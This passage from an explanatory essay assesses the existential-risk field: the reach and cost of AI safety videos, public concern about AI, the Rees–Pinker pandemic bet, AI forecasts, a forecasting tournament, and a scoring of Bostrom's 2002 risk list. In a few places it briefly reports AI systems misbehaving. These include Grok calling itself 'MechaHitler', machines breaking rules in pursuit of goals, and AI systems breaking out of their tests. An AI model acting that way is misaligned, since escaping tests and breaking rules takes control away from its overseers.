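| Rational Animations, a channel of animated films | No figure | $4.4 million | Mainly Open Philanthropy; also the FTX Future Fund |
| Robert Miles's channel | About 32 million minutes watched | About $1 million over ten years, including his time | Partly the Long-Term Future Fund |

The first 80,000 Hours video dramatises a forecast in which AI takes over the world. The second tells how Musk's chatbot Grok came to call itself "MechaHitler". 80,000 Hours had expected the first to get at most 50,000 views. On average, viewers watched 29 percent of it, or nine to ten minutes. The organisation guesses that an hour of viewing is worth between 1/300 and 1/3 as much as an hour of reading its website. It says it doesn't know whether the videos change anyone's behaviour.

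Abramovitch and Chen (2025) tried to compare such channels in *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*. They multiplied the minutes watched by scores for the audience, the clarity of the message and its content, then divided by the cost. They scored Miles's audience 12 and that of Rational Animations 4, which by itself makes a minute of his videos count three times as much. They chose these scores partly because several people said Miles had drawn them into AI safety work.

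One creator, Michaël Trazzi, objected that they had badly undercounted his audience and overstated his costs. With his corrections, his score rose from 18 adjusted minutes per dollar to 389. Abramovitch defended the cost estimate, saying that he had counted unpaid work for every channel. A longer reply, *Rethinking the impact of AI safety videos*, argues that viewing time is the wrong measure if the aim is to get people to act.

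### Awareness, worry and support

People can know about a danger without worrying about it, and can worry without supporting any particular law. Few studies measure all three.

Awareness of AI as a threat to human survival was still limited when researchers asked British adults to name the three most likely causes of human extinction within a century. Only 9 percent mentioned AI, compared with 58 percent for climate change and 42 percent for nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction. Respondents had no list to choose from, so the survey measured which causes came to mind. News coverage can quickly change which causes people think of. After the Existential Risk Observatory showed articles and videos about AI to 500 American and Dutch people, an average of 40 percent of them gave AI a more prominent place among possible causes of extinction.

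The same people's average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century also rose, from 13.5 to 20.3 percent. The researchers did not check whether the increase lasted.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a similar test, which Soares helped run at a talk on his own book. Before and after the talk, 89 people at Harvard estimated the risk of extinction or permanent loss of control if AI companies faced little outside interference. Their average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Most gave the same answer both times, while 29 raised their estimate and 6 lowered it. Of the 15 who knew little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it, though these numbers are too small to mean much.

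The Harvard study had no control group, and people who attend a talk called "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" aren't typical. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median answer to a similar question was 5 percent. The Harvard result is decent evidence that an hour's discussion can shift interested newcomers' views a little, but it doesn't show how the general public would respond or how the attendees will feel a month later.

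The Pew Research Center has repeatedly asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, so its surveys can show long-term trends.

| Year | More concerned than excited |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% |
| 2022 | 38% |
| 2023 | 52% |
| 2024 | 51% |
| 2025 | 50% |

The jump came in the year after the release of ChatGPT. Yudkowsky and Soares's book can't have caused it, because the book appeared after the 2025 survey. The survey question also covers jobs and privacy as well as extinction. MIRI itself attributes much of the later attention to events. When it declared in the autumn of 2026 that a global conversation on AI had begun, it cited a researcher's resignation from Anthropic, calls for a slowdown by company heads and employees, and the year's incidents with AI agents.

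Evidence on support for policies is weaker. Agreement with the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction had little room to grow at the Harvard talk, where it rose from 93 to 96 percent. In 2023, 70 percent of 1,001 American voters agreed with the same statement, but agreeing with it doesn't commit anyone to supporting a law. Noah Wilson ran a pilot study in which people spent about three minutes with material on catastrophic AI risks. Afterwards, 79 percent said they were more concerned and 80 percent said they were more supportive of federal regulation. However, he asked people to report their own change, and many will say that something they have just read affected them.

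*The Day After* gives reason not to assume that worry turns into policy. The film had an enormous audience, but pollsters found little change in Americans' views on nuclear weapons between just before and just after the broadcast. Many Americans already supported a freeze on building more. Voters in eight of nine states had approved one in referendums the year before, after a campaign that began before Schell's articles.

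Warning of extinction may also be a poor way to recruit supporters. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that those about existential risk had the least potential to mobilise people in every demographic group. Messages about jobs and children did best, and the Future of Life Institute later built its alliances around those subjects.

### The dispute over publicity

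Researchers disagree about how bluntly to warn the public. In a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander writes that moderates prefer cautious language because they want to keep the trust of universities, companies and governments. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), he writes, thinks the public is tired of cautious language and might act if someone stated the danger plainly. Alexander notes that each side sincerely believes its message and also thinks it is the better publicity.

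Representative Brad Sherman held up the book at a congressional hearing in January 2026 and later cited it when he announced legislation on controlling AI. Yudkowsky, Soares and other researchers also briefed Senator Bernie Sanders about six months before he announced his bill to ban superintelligence. MIRI raised a record $3.4 million in its end-of-year fundraiser, short of its $6 million target. Together with some large gifts that followed, this roughly tripled the institute's reserves, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser*. Donors were giving much more to AI safety generally by then, so the book may not be the reason for the increase.

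Publicity can also damage trust. A commenter on *Creating Making God*, a proposal for another AI documentary, warned that a misleading film could do more harm than good. The commenter mainly objected that campaigners blur the difference between deepfakes and global catastrophe. Sagan's 1983 campaign supports the concern, since critics used its drama against him when the science changed. Advocates of plain speaking can answer that he got the world's attention, and that careful papers might not have.

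The other fear is that warnings will interest people in making the thing they warn about. In a 1999 memo, Ayman al-Zawahiri of al-Qaeda wrote that the group had noticed biological weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make. Al-Qaeda then tried to produce anthrax and failed. Similarly, Sam Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate progress towards AGI, by getting people interested in it and helping DeepMind find funding. Altman may have been teasing a critic, but Musk read *Superintelligence* and went on to co-found OpenAI, which suggests that the claim had some truth to it. Another book about AI is unlikely to have this effect now that companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on the technology. Publicity could still do serious harm if it drew attention to a weapon that few people had thought of making.

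## How well have the field's warnings and priorities held up?

Humanity's survival in the 24 years since Bostrom's paper is hardly evidence against the field's warnings. If the risk of catastrophe stays constant at *R* per century, the chance of getting through *t* years is (1 − *R*)^(*t*/100). With Ord's estimate of one in six, the chance of surviving 24 years is (5/6)^0.24, or 96 percent. Rees gave civilisation only an even chance of lasting the century, which by the same formula gives an 85 percent chance of surviving the 23 years since his book.

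If someone in 2003 thought Rees's estimate and a risk of practically zero were equally likely to be right, 23 years of survival should lower their probability for Rees's estimate only from 50 percent to 46 percent (0.85/1.85). Survival is strong evidence only against much higher risks. If the risk had been 10 percent a year, humanity would have had an 8 percent chance of surviving since 2002.

Some researchers would discount even that evidence because of survivorship bias, which Sandberg, Ćirković and Bostrom called the "anthropic shadow" in 2010. The field's nearer-term claims and its decisions about which dangers to work on are easier to check.

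### Pandemics before 2020

Existential-risk researchers expected another pandemic, but so did most people who studied infectious disease. At the 2008 Oxford conference, the median participant estimated a 60 percent chance that a natural pandemic would kill at least a million people by 2100.

The 60 percent estimate was probably too low. Three influenza pandemics in the twentieth century each killed about a million people or more. At that rate, the chance of at least one more between 2008 and 2100 was 1 − e^(−2.76), or 94 percent.

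Public-health specialists had given more specific warnings. In 2007 Vincent Cheng and colleagues in Hong Kong reviewed research on SARS, a coronavirus disease that had spread to many countries in 2003. They called related viruses in horseshoe bats, together with the eating of exotic mammals in southern China, "a time bomb". No existential-risk researcher seems to have singled out bat coronaviruses so clearly. In 2018 the World Health Organization (WHO) added "Disease X", an unknown germ that might cause an international epidemic, to its research priorities. In September 2019 an independent panel set up by WHO and the World Bank warned that a fast-moving respiratory virus could kill 50 to 80 million people.

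The field's donors did support some of these specialists. Open Philanthropy was a major funder of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which ran two well-known exercises for officials. In the scenario for the first, held in May 2018, terrorists released an engineered virus. In the scenario for the second, held in October 2019, a new coronavirus passed from bats to pigs to people and killed 65 million.

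The same centre also helped compile an index of how well countries had prepared for epidemics, published that October. The United States ranked first and Britain second, but both then had more Covid-19 deaths per capita than most rich countries. The warning about epidemics held up much better than the ranking of countries' readiness.

Once the outbreak began, some existential-risk researchers reacted quickly. The Oxford institute's forecasting project advised officials from several governments and reached 10,000 users a day, according to Sandberg. Its researchers also helped write a study in *Science*, led by Jan Brauner, of government measures in 41 countries during the first months. The team found that closing schools and universities, limiting gatherings to ten people and closing businesses with a lot of face-to-face contact all reduced the spread considerably. Adding a stay-at-home order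 to these measures had comparatively little further effect.

Covid-19 supports the field's decision to work on pandemics, but it doesn't show unusual foresight. Researchers in the field made a more distinctive claim, that engineered pandemics would be the worst. Covid-19 can't settle that claim, though it might support a related warning about laboratories if the virus escaped from one.

### The bet between Rees and Pinker

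In 2002 Martin Rees predicted on Long Bets, a website for public wagers, that "bioterror or bioerror will lead to one million casualties in a single event". The casualties had to occur within a six-month period starting no later than the end of 2020, and they included people who needed hospital treatment. By "bioerror" Rees meant an accident as harmful as a terrorist attack. The psychologist Steven Pinker took the other side of the bet in 2017. They staked $400, with the winnings to go to charity. In *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (2021), an article he wrote with Pinker, Rees recalled that he "fervently hoped to lose".

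Rees argued that by 2020 thousands or even millions of people would be able to cause a biological catastrophe, and that rules to prevent one would be as hard to enforce as drug laws. Pinker replied that people overestimate the likelihood of disasters they can easily imagine. He added that few people want senseless destruction and fewer still have the skill to engineer a superbug. This is a good argument about terrorists, but a careless scientist could cause an accident without wanting to hurt anyone.

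Pinker also thought that any extreme kind of event that had never happened before was unlikely, but there may have been a precedent in 1977. An influenza strain that spread that year, killing perhaps 700,000 people, was almost identical to viruses from the 1950s, and many virologists suspect that it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial.

Covid-19 caused well over a million casualties within six months, but the bet excluded natural pandemics. When the bet was due to be settled in January 2021, most experts thought the virus had come from an animal, which would have made Pinker the winner. Both men thought a leak from the Wuhan Institute of Virology was still possible, so they agreed to wait.

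In 2022 Rees and Pinker agreed that Rees would win their bet if, by the end of 2024, at least two of 11 named public-health agencies had said that the virus more likely than not came from a laboratory. They took this test from a question on the forecasting website Metaculus, *Before January 1, 2025, will at least two public health agencies claim* (2020). The question later resolved as "No", so Pinker won.

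The science writer Matt Ridley, who had co-written a book sympathetic to the laboratory theory, complained that the rule made this result almost inevitable because most of the 11 agencies had taken no position, China's was unlikely to blame a Chinese laboratory, and Public Health England no longer existed. He overstated the evidence when he wrote that Covid-19 was "exactly what he predicted", but he was right about the rule. It relied on official statements, which are a poor guide to where the virus came from when most agencies make none.

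Shortly before the deadline, Pinker told Ridley that he would put the probability of a laboratory leak at 0.6. Rees also thought the odds had shifted that way. Pinker won the bet, though both men thought he probably deserved to lose. In *Betting men*, a letter to the *Spectator*, Pinker (2024) replied that a bet needs a fixed test and a deadline, and agreed that his win did not resolve the scientific question.

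Scientists and governments still disagree about the origin of COVID-19. In January 2025 the CIA favoured a laboratory origin, but with low confidence, and Fortune (2025) reported that the agency had reanalysed old intelligence rather than found new evidence. That June, WHO's scientific advisers concluded that the available evidence favoured an animal source. According to WHO, China had not shared hundreds of early genetic sequences or enough information about the Wuhan laboratories. In February 2026, 23 of the advisers repeated in Nature's *COVID’s origins* that most of the peer-reviewed evidence favours an animal source. The White House now backs the laboratory theory, though Al Jazeera found no new scientific study on the web page where the White House argues for it.

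The published evidence makes it more likely than not that Rees was wrong about this pandemic, though not obviously so. Most of the information that might settle the question is in China.

### Dated forecasts about AI

Some early predictions about AI were far too bold. In 1999 Yudkowsky, then about 20, expected a war fought with nanotechnology before 2015 and a self-improving AI that would rapidly surpass people around 2020. He has since disowned much of his early writing.

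Bostrom made a more careful forecast in a paper first written in 1997, estimating that computers would match the processing power of a human brain between 2004 and 2024. The fastest supercomputer passed his highest estimate for the brain, 10^17 operations per second, in 2018. He was therefore right about how fast hardware would improve, but nobody knows whether his estimates of the brain's processing power were correct. He also expected superhuman AI within the first third of the century, which ends around 2033, so that forecast could still come true.

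By the time AI had become the field's main concern, its forecasts more often underestimated how fast the technology would advance. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom wrote that a program might beat the world champion at the board game Go in about ten years if progress continued at its recent rate. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, less than two years later.

The Oxford institute also helped to survey AI researchers about their field's future. In 2016 the median respondent expected AI to write high-school essays by 2026 and drive lorries by 2027. Chatbots could write good essays by 2023. Driverless lorries began carrying commercial freight in Texas in 2025, though only on a few routes. In the 2022 survey, researchers gave an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2060, and a year later they moved that date forward to 2047.

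Open Philanthropy, the field's largest donor, made a similar correction. In 2020 its researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated an even chance that AI capable of transforming the world economy would arrive by about 2050, and two years later she moved the date to 2040. People can also overcorrect. 80,000 Hours, for instance, has already moved its expected date for AGI from 2030 to a later date.

These are forecasts of what AI can do. Forecasts of harm are harder to date. Bostrom warned that machines would break rules in pursuit of their goals, and the incidents of 2026 support that warning, but he didn't say when it would happen.

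### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The tournament that supplied the *Lancet* commission's AI figures began in June 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute wanted to find out whether superforecasters and experts on catastrophic risks could agree about those risks. Superforecasters are people with a measured record of unusually accurate predictions, mostly about events no more than a year or two away. The 169 participants, about half from each group, spent four months on the questions.

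The participants first made their forecasts alone, then discussed them with people from their own group, and then in mixed teams. Finally, they read another team's arguments. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the organisers wanted to reward good explanations as well as accuracy. They could not wait until 2100 to award the prizes, so for distant questions they scored people partly on how well they predicted other participants' answers.

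The median estimates of the chance of human extinction by 2100, which the organisers defined as fewer than 5,000 survivors, were:

| Cause | Superforecasters | Experts on the subject |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Engineered germs | 0.01% | 1% |
| Nuclear war | 0.07% | 0.55% |
| Any cause | 1% | 6% |

Both groups ranked AI as the greatest risk, but the experts' estimate of the danger was about eight times the superforecasters'. For engineered germs, the experts' estimate was 100 times as high.

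The debate barely narrowed these gaps. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views, despite incentives to share their best arguments. People may have little reason to change their minds on a question that won't be settled in their lifetime. The experts had also chosen to spend their careers on these dangers, so they were probably more worried than average from the start.

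The Forecasting Research Institute then brought together 22 people who disagreed about the risk from AI. The worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent, and the sceptics put it at 0.12 percent. The participants looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best they found was expected to narrow the gap of about 20 percentage points by only one point.

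The two groups nearly agreed, however, about the next thousand years. The sceptics estimated a 30 percent chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or widespread misery, and the worried group estimated 40 percent. Much of their dispute was about how soon AI might become dangerous.

### The first 38 answers

By the middle of 2025, the organisers knew the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Both groups had underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what actually happened:

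| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Best score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On each of the four questions, the experts gave the actual result two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. The four results are closer to one piece of evidence than to four, because a model that improves at mathematics usually improves at other things too. If they were independent, multiplying the ratios would favour the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1.

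The experts had no such advantage elsewhere. Both they and the superforecasters were too optimistic about climate technology. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did much better than educated members of the public, but the typical participant was no more accurate than simple formulas that assumed no change or continued the current trend.

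The organisers had hoped that short-term accuracy would show whose long-term estimates to trust, but the most accurate participants were neither more nor less worried about 2100 than the least accurate. Someone who correctly predicts an AI capability, such as winning a gold medal in mathematics, can still be wrong about whether AI will kill anyone.

The next large set of answers is due in 2030. One question is whether Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and the experts 9 percent.

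### Warnings that faded and dangers noticed late

Self-replicating nanotechnology is the clearest example of a danger that once dominated the field and then almost disappeared from it. In 1986 Eric Drexler introduced the idea of "grey goo", tiny machines that copy themselves until they have consumed all life. In 2004 he and Chris Phoenix wrote that factories could make things atom by atom without self-replicating machines, and that an accident of this kind was therefore easy to avoid. They still worried about deliberate misuse. The chemist Richard Smalley doubted that self-replicating machines of this kind could work at all, and nobody has built one.

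Researchers were slow to change their view of nanotechnology. Participants in the 2008 survey still ranked nanotechnology weapons equal with AI as the most likely cause of extinction. By 2020, Ord did not list nanotechnology separately in his table. Everyone could see that Ehrlich was wrong because he had predicted famines in a particular decade, but most warnings about nanotechnology had no date, so the field could drop the subject without anyone having to admit a mistake. Sandberg thinks that progress in AI and protein engineering may yet revive the subject.

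The field also missed some dangers or recognised them late. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* against creating mirror-image bacteria. Immune systems detect germs partly by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to detect mirror-image ones, which could then infect people, animals and plants. Some of the scientists had previously hoped to make such organisms. Mirror life did not appear on any of the field's early lists of dangers, although Bostrom's category of engineered germs could be stretched to include it.

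Researchers ranked climate change near the bottom of their lists of risks. They wrote mostly about whether it could make the Earth uninhabitable, which few climate scientists expect. Most detailed work on how warming might combine with war, hunger and weak governments came in the 2020s.

### Scoring Bostrom's list

It is fairer to score a list written before the events than to pick examples afterwards, since pandemics and AI would make the field look wise and nanotechnology would make it look foolish. Bostrom's 2002 paper lists 11 "bangs", or ways for humanity to die out fairly suddenly, in rough order of probability. None of them has happened, so the last column gives a judgement of whether the case for worrying about each one is stronger or weaker than in 2002.

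| Rank | Danger | Since 2002 | Case for worry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology | Nobody has built the necessary machines | Weaker |
| 2 | Nuclear war | Fewer warheads, but North Korea has the bomb and the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals has expired | About the same |
| 3 | Someone shuts down the simulation we live in | No possible evidence | Cannot be scored |
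| 4 | Badly programmed superintelligence | AI has advanced quickly, and some systems have broken out of their tests | Stronger |
| 5 | Engineered germs | Scientists have made bird flu spread between ferrets and built horsepox from ordered DNA | Stronger |
| 6 | Nanotechnology accident | Drexler himself now thinks it easy to avoid | Weaker |
| 7 | Something unforeseen | Mirror life, perhaps | Cannot be scored |
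| 8 | Physics experiment | The Large Hadron Collider has run since 2008 without harm | Weaker |
| 9 | Natural disease | Covid-19 killed millions but came nowhere near causing extinction | About the same |
| 10 | Asteroid or comet | Astronomers have found most of the large asteroids near Earth, and NASA has changed the orbit of a small one | Weaker |
| 11 | Runaway global warming | The planet has warmed, but a runaway effect still looks very unlikely | About the same |

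The case is stronger for two dangers, weaker for four and much the same for three. Others might score some rows differently. Someone who thinks Covid-19 exposed how badly governments cooperate might call the case for natural disease stronger. But it would be hard to defend Bostrom's first choice, or to deny that the fourth and fifth have become more pressing.

The case for worrying about a risk can weaken without the original warning having been wrong. Astronomers searched for large asteroids partly because people had warned about them, and their findings are the main reason to worry less. By contrast, nobody did anything to prevent grey goo, which turned out to be much harder to make than Bostrom and Joy had feared.

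The paper's other three classes, which Bostrom called "crunches", "shrieks" and "whimpers", are harder to assess. They include a permanent world dictatorship and the slow loss of human values, and it could take centuries to find out whether he was right about them.

A donor who had followed Bostrom's ranking in 2002 would have spent the most on nanotechnology. The field was lucky that large donations arrived only after 2014, when most researchers had moved on to AI and engineered pandemics. AI safety had few researchers then, and their early work has become more useful as AI has improved. The field's priorities are easiest to question on nuclear war, which gets very little of its money even though it was second on Bostrom's list and the case for worrying about it has not weakened.
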